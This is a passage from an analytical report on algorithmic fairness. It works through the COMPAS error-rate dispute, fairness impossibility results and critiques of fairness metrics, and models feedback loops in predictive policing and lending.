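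They calculated the error rates for 7,214 people with two full years of records. They treated any score above 4, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
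| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

The developer, Northpointe, analysed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company based its case on predictive parity, the last row of the table. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of those who were Black and 59 percent of those who were white had a new arrest, so these scores indicated roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was also well calibrated by race.

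Both sets of figures could be right because they answer different questions about the same people. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 who had no new arrest. Predictive parity divides the 1,369 correctly flagged ones by the 2,174 with medium or high scores. The base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and putting ProPublica's counts into the identity gives

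Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45

White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23.

With nearly equal predictive values, some imbalance in the errors was therefore unavoidable, but the base rates alone do not explain its size. The first factor is 1.6 times as large for Black defendants, while the false positive rate is 1.9 times as large. The rest comes from the last factor, because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended and only 52 percent of the white ones. Northpointe's defence shows that the company could not have removed every gap while keeping predictive parity, but it does not show that this particular gap was necessary.

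Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level, while keeping the predictive value at the white level, would have raised the Black false negative rate to about 70 percent.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a smaller difference but a larger ratio than before. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap either. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

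Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year datasets, so the exact percentages call for some caution, although the identity holds for any counts. ProPublica and Northpointe also both measured reoffending by arrests, but Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. Any label bias in the arrests therefore weakens Northpointe's evidence as much as ProPublica's.

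### When near misses are good enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few institutions need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what becomes possible if the groups' rates may differ by a few percentage points. For one combination of conditions (equal false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy), they derived a formula. If m is the permitted margin and g the gap in base rates, the share of all conceivable pairs of error rates that can satisfy the conditions is

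4m/g − 4m²/g².

With a margin of 5 points, the share is 75 percent when the gap is 20 points and 36 percent when it is 50. These shares include pairs of error rates that no sensible institution would accept, so they measure what is mathematically possible and are a poor guide to how many good models are available.

Bell and colleagues then replaced accuracy with predictive value and searched five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and American census data. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and grouping, they found at least one list of people that approximately met all three conditions. Such lists were easiest to find when base rates were close to each other and to 50 percent, predictions were good and the list was short. A 5-point margin was usually enough for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and sometimes for gaps of up to 20. No list met the conditions for a German exam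 in Ukraine, where base rates were 27 percent for rural pupils and 9 percent for urban ones.

The search chose people using their recorded outcomes, which a lender cannot know in advance, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds. The researchers acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* offers one method, which adjusts a finished model's output to come as close as possible to meeting three conflicting conditions.

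Nor does the result contradict the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that as the margin shrinks towards zero, base rates must approach equality or predictions must approach perfection. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe what happens in between. For a model whose scores are right on average across the whole population,

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance in scores = E × D.

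E is the model's mean squared error. D is a group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. In the worked example, the high-rate group makes up 71 percent of those with the outcome and 38 percent of those without, so D is 33 points. If that group's base rate were 25 percent instead of 50, D would be about 7 points, and the total unfairness would be roughly a fifth as large for the same squared error. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another, whereas a more accurate model reduces the total. But the total is a net figure, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

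A small difference between false positive rates can also hide a large ratio. Suppose the system in the worked example becomes much more selective and finds only 10 percent of the people with the outcome, while its PPV stays at 0.6. The false positive rates fall to 6.7 and 1.7 percent, which just meets a 5-point margin, but people without the outcome are still four times as likely to be flagged in the high-rate group. These error rates may be acceptable for a school with a few tutoring places, but they are harder to defend in a court that jails the people the system flags.

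*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that, in small subgroups, standard measures often register noise as a violation. With 100 harmless defendants and a true false positive rate of 20 percent, chance alone can move the measured rate by 8 points, which is more than the margin.

### Who bears the errors

When the conditions conflict, choosing one also determines who suffers from the mistakes. The worked example allows at least these three policies:

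| Held equal | Left unequal (high-rate, low-rate group) | Wrongly flagged | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and TPR, both at 60% | FPR: 40%, 10% | 200 and 80 | 200 and 80 |
| PPV at 60%, FPR at 10% | TPR: 15%, 60% | 50 and 80 | 425 and 80 |
| TPR at 60%, FPR at 40% | PPV: 60%, 27% | 200 and 320 | 200 and 80 |

In a court, the first policy puts the heaviest burden on harmless defendants in the high-rate group. The second spares many of them but releases more people who will reoffend, and whose victims may well live in the same neighbourhoods. The third equalises error rates by wrongly flagging 240 more people in the low-rate group, without helping anyone in the high-rate group. A better model could improve on all three, but calculation cannot determine how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6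 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, a range wide enough to justify very different thresholds.

She also worked out what unequal errors do to punishment. If flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and all others the minimum, the gap between two groups' average penalties, among people who do not reoffend, is

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score were jailed for 60 days and no one else were jailed, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 13 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend, based on ProPublica's rates. This rule is hypothetical, and real judges can depart from the score. If a high score led to help instead, such as drug treatment, the same difference in rates would give Black defendants more of it.

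The best fairness condition therefore depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. These are sensible defaults, but people with different stakes in a decision can still disagree about which condition matters most. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, while a judge who has only the score to rely on needs that score to be calibrated.

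In lending, the choice of rule can greatly change who gets a loan. Barocas and colleagues compared four rules using credit scores and repayment records for 174,047 Americans, assuming that a default costs a lender six times what a repaid loan earns. When the lender set thresholds purely for profit, the share of reliable borrowers who got a loan was twice as high among Asian applicants as among Black applicants. Equal selection rates closed the gap in approvals, but the share of eventual defaulters who received loans was then more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group. Equal error rates removed both differences, but required a different threshold for each group and earned less profit than a single threshold would have.

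## Arguments that fairness definitions can preserve inequality

An institution can satisfy one of these conditions exactly and still leave the gap between two groups as wide as before, or widen it. Critics explain this in several ways and disagree about what institutions should do instead.

### Equal treatment of equal merit

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees it expects to add most to profits. The company promotes Emily and Greg, who are white, but not their Black colleagues Lakisha and Jamal. The algorithm had predicted that Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal more likely to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. In Kasy's example, an economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit as intended.

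Most definitions of fairness support the economist, in Kasy's view, because they permit unequal treatment that follows "merit", and merit means whatever the company wants to predict. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had worked this out mainly for predictive parity, which they write as

E[M | W = 1, A = a] = E[M | W = 1, A = b].

One definition of fairness requires that the people a company hires from each group be equally productive on average. If merit, meaning productivity, is either 0 or 1 and the employer can predict it perfectly, hiring for maximum profit always meets this condition, because everyone hired has a merit of 1. The condition takes no account of why one group has more people with a merit of 1 than the other.

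Invented numbers can illustrate one of their examples. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would be productive and 60 of 100 in another, and hiring an applicant is profitable if their chance of being productive is above 50 percent. An employer who knows only each applicant's group hires all 200. This violates predictive parity, since 80 percent of the hires from the first group are productive but only 60 percent from the second. If the employer then buys a test that identifies productive applicants without error, it hires only the 140 who would be productive. This satisfies predictive parity, but the employer now rejects 60 people, 40 of them from the second group.

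The example shows only that meeting the condition is no evidence that the resulting inequality is acceptable. It does not show that hiring on merit is wrong, and most patients would want a hospital to choose its surgeons with such a test.

The conditions also cover only what happens inside one system. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, two groups are the same size and half of each is qualified. A job pays one unit of income, and everyone in the richer group already has one unit from elsewhere. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone in the poorer group and the qualified half of the richer group, so everyone ends up with one or two units. Predictive parity fails because half the hires from the poorer group are unqualified. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only qualified people and predictive parity holds, but the unqualified half of the poorer group,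 a quarter of the population, has no income.

Kasirzadeh traces this narrowness to theories of distributive justice, which most metrics follow by measuring how a good such as loans is distributed while omitting the power relations that make people need loans. Narayanan (2025) gives an example from hiring in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Employers use automated personality tests and one-way video interviews mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build these tools. A metric that compares applicants within one system cannot measure that difference.

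The fairness conditions also omit inequality within groups. Kasy and Abebe used the COMPAS data from Broward County to estimate how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores.

| Scores | New arrest among those flagged (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Spread of jail time among all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower for Black defendants, one point higher for white | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 days |
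| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 days |

The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Predictive parity improves with each row, but the racial gap in jail time roughly doubles from the first row to the second. From the second row to the third, the gap hardly changes, but the spread more than doubles. These are rough estimates that assume scores were effectively random among defendants with the same age, record and other listed traits, which the researchers call a strong assumption. Perfect prediction also gives everyone a score of either 1 or 10, which alone would make jail times differ more.

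Kasy later proved that as an employer's profit approaches the maximum, the gaps between groups in true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values all shrink towards zero. Selection rates will still differ between groups that differ in merit. Kasy concludes that most fairness conditions express the interests of the decision-maker. But the maximum in this proof is the profit of an employer who knows everyone's productivity in advance, and real institutions are far from that. In the American credit data, the lender earned less with equal error rates than with thresholds set purely for profit. These conditions therefore constrain a lender whose predictions are mediocre, and Kasy's conclusion is too sweeping for most systems in use.

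Kasy and Abebe prefer to estimate how an algorithm changes the distribution of income, jail time or other outcomes that matter to the people affected, and to ask who chose its objective. They also propose inferring a decision-maker's priorities from its decisions. Suppose a training place costs an agency €1,000. If the agency gives one to a person whose income will rise by €500, it must value each euro of that person's income at more than €2. If it refuses one to a person who would gain €2,000, it must value each euro of that person's income at less than 50 cents. This analysis needs good evidence on how the training affects different people, and somebody still has to decide which priorities are right.

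### Metrics that a perfect copy of the past would pass

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, offer a quick way to test a fairness metric by asking whether a model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Suppose managers used to hire 30 percent of the men who applied and 15 percent of equally qualified women. A model that copied all of these decisions would have no false positives or false negatives for either sex, so it would satisfy equal error rates and predictive parity and fail only on equal selection rates.

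Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduces the labels in its data is guaranteed to pass it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. They class 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of these qualify only where perfect prediction is possible without using race or sex. The bias-transforming metrics include equal selection rates and counterfactual fairness.

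Their concern is partly legal. They read European non-discrimination law as aiming to change unequal conditions as well as to treat like cases alike, and they argue that an institution using a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the disparities it carries forward. One of the alternatives they favour compares selection rates among people who match on a stated factor, such as salary. The institution then has to name the factor it considers a legitimate reason for a difference, and others can dispute that choice.

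The argument's strength depends on what the label records. It is convincing where the label is a past decision, as in the hiring example. But where the label is whether a patient has breast cancer, a model that reproduces it perfectly diagnoses every patient correctly, and requiring equal selection rates would force doctors to treat the same share of men as of women. Repayment and arrest fall in between, because they reflect both what people did and how lenders, employers and the police treated them. Wachter and colleagues accept that bias-transforming metrics can also do harm, since equal selection rates in lending could drive people who cannot repay into bankruptcy. The test identifies metrics that cannot detect a bad label, but it does not show whether a particular label is bad.

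### Making the better-off group worse off

A fairness condition that requires only equality can be met by lowering the higher figure, which philosophers call levelling down. Kasy and Abebe's third example is a case of this. Group A has 25 people at each productivity level of 0, 1, 2 and 3, while group B has 50 people at level 1 and 50 at level 2. Hiring someone costs 0.7, so the employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1. The average productivity of those hired is 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B, which violates predictive parity.

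The employer could comply by also hiring the 25 unproductive members of group A, which would cost it 25 × 0.7 = 17.5. Or it could turn away the 50 people in group B whose productivity is 1, which would cost only 50 × 0.3 = 15. An employer that cares about profit will turn them away, which leaves those 50 people without the jobs and helps nobody in group A.

In a similar experiment in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), making an algorithm equalise the false discovery rate, the share of its positive predictions that are wrong, raised that rate for both groups in one dataset. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes such results to strict egalitarianism, the view that justice consists solely in equality, which the field adopted by default. *Designing equitable algorithms*, by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, likewise argues that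 popular constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), goes further, concluding that the usual definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on all the goals at stake.

The levelling-down objection applies mainly to goods that are not fixed in quantity, such as accurate diagnoses. If a programme has a fixed number of places, a place withheld from one group normally goes to another, so a fairness constraint redistributes benefits without destroying them. Even where levelling down is a danger, the remedy is fairly simple. A hospital could require its model to detect at least 80 percent of cases in every group, and making the model worse for men would not help it meet that requirement for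 women.

### When groups differ in risk

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers makes a different objection to comparing error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from a common practice, which is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. For a court, detention is worthwhile if

risk ≥ cost of detention ÷ value of preventing a crime.

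If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the court should detain everyone who has at least a 50 percent risk of committing a crime if released, regardless of group. A hypothetical example with exactly correct risk estimates shows how this rule affects error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released (risk 20%) | 500 | 800 |
| Detained (risk 60%) | 500 | 200 |
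| Detained people who would not have offended | 200 | 80 |
| All people who would not have offended | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court applies the same risk threshold to both groups, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group A because more of its members are above the threshold. To equalise the rates, the court could detain 200 people from group B whose risk is only 20 percent, 160 of whom would not have offended. It could instead release 333 high-risk people from group A, about 200 of whom would offend. If it detained the extra people from group B, an audit of false positive rates would show no disparity, even though the court was holding group B to a harsher standard.

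This difficulty is called infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it depends on both how risk is spread within a group and where the threshold lies. Predictive values are averages of the same kind, so Corbett-Davies and Goel reject Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as ProPublica's criticism. They also think calibration guarantees little. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If white and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas.

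Corbett-Davies and Goel's single threshold depends on the risk estimates being right. If heavier policing had produced the extra high scores in group A, the 33 percent would be a sign of it, and a court would be seriously mistaken to dismiss it as a statistical effect. They acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violence, which probably suffer less from uneven recording. They also accept that different thresholds might be justified if, say, detention did more damage in one community than in another.

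The merit argument also applies to the single threshold, because that rule accepts any real difference in risk, whatever caused it. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to the standard metrics and would return to treating equal risks equally. Kasy and Abebe also object to the metrics, but they see that principle as the problem.

### Scarcity and the ratio of selection chances

So far, better prediction has mostly looked like a good thing. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that when an agency can help only a few of the people who need it, a more accurate ranking widens the relative gap between groups. In their model, each person has a true level of risk or need, Z. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the average is μ_A in group A and μ_B in group B. The difference between the averages, μ_A − μ_B, is Δ. The agency does not observe Z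 and ranks people by a score

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε,

where ε is random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The number ρ measures accuracy. At 1 the score equals true need, and at 0 it is pure noise. The agency selects everybody whose score exceeds a threshold t, which rises as places become scarcer. D is the chance of selection in group A divided by the chance in group B.

Scores in each group also follow a bell curve, centred on ρμ_A or ρμ_B. Far out in its tail, the chance of exceeding t is roughly the height of the curve at t divided by the distance from the centre. The height is proportional to exp(−x²/2) at a distance x. As t rises, the two distances become almost equal in proportion, so what matters is the ratio of the heights:

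ln D ≈ −½(t − ρμ_A)² + ½(t − ρμ_B)² = tρΔ − ½ρ²(μ_A² − μ_B²).

The t² terms cancel, and the last term does not change with t. As places become scarcer, D therefore grows roughly in proportion to

exp(t × ρ × Δ).

Because the three quantities are multiplied together, greater accuracy matters more when t is high. The following table applies the model to two groups of equal size with averages of 0.8 and 0.3, using exact tail probabilities instead of the approximation.

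| Share selected | Accuracy (ρ) | Threshold (t) | Chance in A | Chance in B | Ratio (D) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | 1.00 | 42.1% | 24.2% | 1.7 | 17.9 |
| 33% | 0.4 | 0.66 | 36.8% | 29.5% | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.87% | 1 | 3.00 | 1.39% | 0.35% | 4.0 | 1.04 |
| 0.87% | 0.4 | 2.61 | 1.10% | 0.64% | 1.7 | 0.46 |

Replacing the noisy ranking with an exact one raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1.7 when a third of the population gets a place, and from 1.7 to 4.0 when fewer than one person in a hundred does.

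Moon and colleagues tested the pattern on two sets of records. The first covered 583 families known to the Children's Aid Society of Toronto. The researchers used a language model to mark whether each of 37,201 case notes documented progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that documented no progress. They then compared families served by teams in inner and outer Toronto. The second set covered 135,482 American breast-cancer patients. The researchers trained a model to predict death from the disease within five years, without using race, and compared Black and white patients.

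| Share selected | Toronto: inner, outer | Ratio | Breast cancer: Black, white | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 49.7%, 42.9% | 1.2 | 58.7%, 43.1% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 32.6%, 21.5% | 1.5 | 37.3%, 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1%, 3.2% | 2.8 | 8.8%, 4.5% | 2.0 |

In both datasets the ratio rose as the researchers selected fewer people, and adding random noise to the scores flattened the rise. The evidence for the effect of scarcity is fairly good, though the Toronto figures at 5 percent rest on about 30 families. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the researchers treated their own scores as the truth and then degraded them, and random noise will pull two groups' chances together in almost any ranking. They did not observe an agency whose gap widened after it adopted a better model.

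The amount of noise is also hard to interpret. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the Toronto scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.2. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, even a ρ of 0.8 would produce a ranking that was mostly noise.

### Whether a larger ratio is unjust

The choice of measure affects how alarming the result looks. In the model, the ratio more than doubles as places become scarcer, but the gap in percentage points falls from 17.9 to about 1. Among the cancer patients, the gap falls from 15.6 points to 4.3. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that every group's chance is small under rationing, so differences in points will look small however the agency distributes the places. They also argue that if D rises from 2 to 10, members of the less favoured group experience a partly open system as a closed one. That is a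 fair description of how applying may feel, but the gap in points measures how many people are affected, which is about 100 in 10,000 at a selection rate of 0.87 percent.

The group this model favours has the greater need. In the cancer records, 10.7 percent of the Black patients and 5.5 percent of the white patients died of the disease within five years, a ratio of 2.0. When 5 percent of patients were selected, Black patients were also 2.0 times as likely to be chosen. If selection meant faster treatment, many people would call that ratio just, and a rule that equalised the chances would take places from the group with twice the death rate. The same ratio would place a heavier burden on Black patients if selection meant a fraud investigation. Moon and colleagues say their result applies to both benefits and burdens.

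Noise also lowers the average need of the people selected. In the worked example, that average is 3.3 under the exact ranking, compared with 0.55 in the whole population. With a ρ of 0.4, it falls to 1.7, and the agency selects only about 8 percent of the people whom the exact ranking would have picked.

The result is most troubling where Δ comes from bad records. Suppose the two groups are equally needy and the whole difference of 0.5 is label bias. A model that predicted the faulty label perfectly would then give one group four times the other's chance of a place when places are very scarce, and each improvement in measured accuracy towards that point would widen the gap.

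Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies calculate D for several budgets before adopting a ranking. If D rises steeply, an agency could put people into broad bands and draw lots within each band, or add places. The repaired welfare office already has such bands because it gives only two scores. If its staff could make only 200 checks instead of 2,000 and drew lots among the households with irregular hours, about 6 percent of immigrant households and 1 percent of settled ones would face a check. The ratio would still be six to one, so bands keep it from growing but don't remove the existing gap.

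An agency could also divide its budget between categories of people in fixed shares. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare this with strict ranking, which gives the highest category everything until all its members have a place. With strict ranking, relative differences between categories can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. With fixed shares, each category's chances fall in the same proportion and never reach zero, but somebody in great need may lose out to somebody in less need from another category.

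### Metrics as diagnostics

These arguments are strongest against using fairness metrics as goals, and there is a reasonable case for keeping the metrics as diagnostics. Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, regards unequal error rates as meaningful but thinks a system should never be required to satisfy fairness metrics, which can at best alert people that the whole process around an algorithm may be discriminatory. Wachter and colleagues agree that the choice of metric matters less for investigating a system than for making decisions with it. Kasy, who would judge algorithms by their effects on welfare, still wants researchers to study bias because it is one of the mechanisms behind unequal welfare and one where policy can intervene.

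Corbett-Davies and Goel are more critical and consider the popular metrics poor tools even for detecting discrimination. Their example partly supports them, since a gap of 33 to 11 percent can arise without any double standard. But the gap also means that harmless members of one group are jailed three times as often as those of the other, which a court ought to know whatever the cause. It gives investigators a reason to check how the police recorded the outcomes, whether the threshold is the same for everyone and whether the court needs to detain so many people. A court that aimed only to close the gap could do so by jailing low-risk people from the other group, without investigating any of these questions.

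The absence of a gap between groups is also weak evidence of fairness. Software that scored applicants at random would select every group at about the same rate and pass a bias audit. Narayanan describes a test in which journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, and the hiring software Retorio gave the altered video a much higher score. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor of such software has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance.

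## Models of how decisions change the people and data that follow

A loan changes the borrower's finances and a patrol adds records to a database, and the next decisions are based on the updated finances and records. Error rates and selection rates don't measure these changes because they describe a population at one moment. Researchers study this part of unequal interaction with simple models, in which they write a rule for each change and apply it repeatedly.

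### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts of a city have the same amount of crime. By chance, the police have 11 past records from the east and 10 from the west. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more records, and it records one incident there. After 100 days the counts are 111 and 10. The east's share of the records has risen from 52 to 92 percent although crime has not changed, and the police can cite the figures as proof that they were right to patrol there. This is a feedback loop, because each patrol adds a record that sends the next patrol to the same district. It produces a kind of label bias that grows as the police keep using the records to assign patrols.

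In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that forecasts where crime will happen. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, so each one temporarily raises the predicted risk of more in the same area. The forecasts would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac added the incidents that the extra patrols would discover, the forecasts moved far from the pair's estimates of actual drug use, which were based on public-health data. Lum summarised the work in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

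PredPol usually answered such criticism by saying that its algorithm used no data on race, according to The Markup (2021), an American news outlet. Leaving out race does not help much, because the loop can arise from incident counts alone. The Markup also noted that Lum and Isaac did not examine forecasts that PredPol had made for a police force, which limits their study.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. They modelled each record as a ball in an urn, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A district's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of the records, which is a less extreme rule than always patrolling the district with the most records.

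If crime is equal in the two districts, each district's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If the east starts with 11 records and the other district with 10, the east has roughly a two-thirds chance of ending up with between 42 and 63 percent of patrols. Neither district ends up with all the patrols, but the police never learn that crime is equal, however many records they collect.

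If crime differs even slightly, one district eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of patrols that find a crime on 11 percent of visits to one district and 10 percent of visits to the other. Their theorem concerns the infinitely long run, though, and the urn moves very slowly when the rates are this close. Ignoring chance, the records grow so that

growth factor in the busier district = (growth factor in the other)^1.1.

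If both districts start with 10 records, the busier one does not receive two thirds of the patrols until it has about 20,000 records and the other has 10,000.

The drift is faster if old records expire, because new records are then not outweighed by an ever larger stock of old ones. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data, giving each record a 1 percent chance of expiring in each round. One Oakland neighbourhood had 609 drug records and another had 7, but estimated drug use in the first was only 1.6 times as high. Patrols sent in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first neighbourhood 61 percent of the time, but in the simulation all of them eventually went there.

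They also proposed a correction. If the police spend 90 percent of their days in the east, nine tenths of the crimes they discover will be there even when the districts are equal. They should therefore discard 90 percent of the eastern discoveries and 10 percent of the western ones. If λ is the chance that a patrol finds a crime, the records they keep per day are

East: 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ

West: 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ.

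Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. With this correction, the simulated urn and a simulated version of PredPol both settled around the right shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

The correction works only if the police visit every district sometimes. In the example with 111 and 10 records, the police never go west, so they would have to send some patrols there regardless of the counts, just as a bank with selective labels has to lend to some people it normally refuses. Ensign and colleagues also assume that patrols discover crime in proportion to how much there is, an assumption that fails if officers stop and search people more readily in one district.

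### Crimes that victims report

Much police data comes from victims, whose calls do not depend on where the patrols go. Ensign and colleagues accept that such reports weaken the feedback loop but conclude that they cannot remove it. Their own formula, however, implies that reports can weaken the loop more than this conclusion suggests. If reports and discoveries count equally and the rates are again 11 and 10 percent, the busier district has 52.4 percent of the crime and ends up with 53.6 percent of the patrols, instead of all of them. If crime is equal, each district gets exactly half.

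Victims' reports do much less to limit runaway feedback if the police always go where the count is highest. Suppose victims in each district of the first example also report one crime a day. After 100 days the counts are 211 and 110, so the east has 66 percent of the records, compared with 92 percent without the reports, but every patrol still goes east. Simulated PredPol forecasts also remained prone to runaway feedback when many of the incidents came from reports. Reports can do little to limit the feedback for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who would call the police.

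More recent simulations suggest that the process is uneven. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three policing systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Racial inequality in treatment tended to grow in most scenarios, but it could subside and then return when the pattern of reported crime shifted. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating the long-term fairness of software, includes a policing loop with synthetic crimes. Both simulate the patrols, so they show how a loop could develop under stated rules but can't establish how strong it is in any real police force.

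### Loans that lower credit scores

A decision can also feed back through the finances of the person it concerns. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness rule. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

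75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is zero when p = 2/3. A loan to someone less likely to repay than that will lower her score on average.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's own break-even repayment rate is 80 percent. A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses people whose chance of repaying is between 67 and 80 percent, although a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more to a group helps that group up to a point, but harms it if the bank has to lend to too many people whose chance of repaying is below 67 percent.

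A hypothetical group of 300 applicants, 100 at each risk level, illustrates the turning point. One unit of profit is what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in the borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.8 |
| 30% | −2.5 | −82.5 |

If the bank lends only to the safest 100, the group's average score rises by 17.5 points. If it also lends to the middle 100, the average rises by 23.8 points. If it lends to everybody, the average falls by 3.8 points.

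Under a rule of equal selection rates, the share of applicants the bank lends to depends partly on the size of the other group. Suppose everyone in the other group has a 90 percent chance of repaying. If that group also has 300 applicants, the bank earns most by lending to two thirds of each group. The rule then helps the riskier group, although 100 reliable applicants from the other group go without a loan. If the other group has 3,000 applicants, refusing a third of them would forgo 500 units of profit, while lending to the 100 riskiest applicants loses only 250. The bank therefore lends to everyone, and the group the rule was meant to help ends up with lower scores. This makes small minorities especially vulnerable to this kind of harm.

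Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, lending to the same share of each group lowered Black borrowers' average score. Maximising profit did not lower it, nor did lending to the same share of reliable borrowers in each group. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three policies lowered the average.

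The good record of the profit-maximising bank follows from the assumption that the bank needs a higher repayment rate to break even than the borrower does. That is plausible for an ordinary bank, which can lose the whole loan but earns only interest. A lender that makes its money from late fees may have different incentives.

The scores and repayment rates are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the changes of 75 and 150 points rather than estimating them. The model also assumes that refusal doesn't affect applicants. This is questionable if someone needs the loan to buy a car to get to work or, in hiring, if many employers use the same vendor's software and so repeat the same refusal.

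Measurement error strengthens the case for fairness rules when it makes the bank underestimate how likely a group is to repay. The bank then lends that group too little to begin with, so more of the extra loans under the rules go to people who benefit. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a bank could maximise the group's average score directly, within a limit on lost profit. In the invented group, the bank would lend to the safest 200 applicants and lose 25 units of profit.

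### When lending more pays the bank

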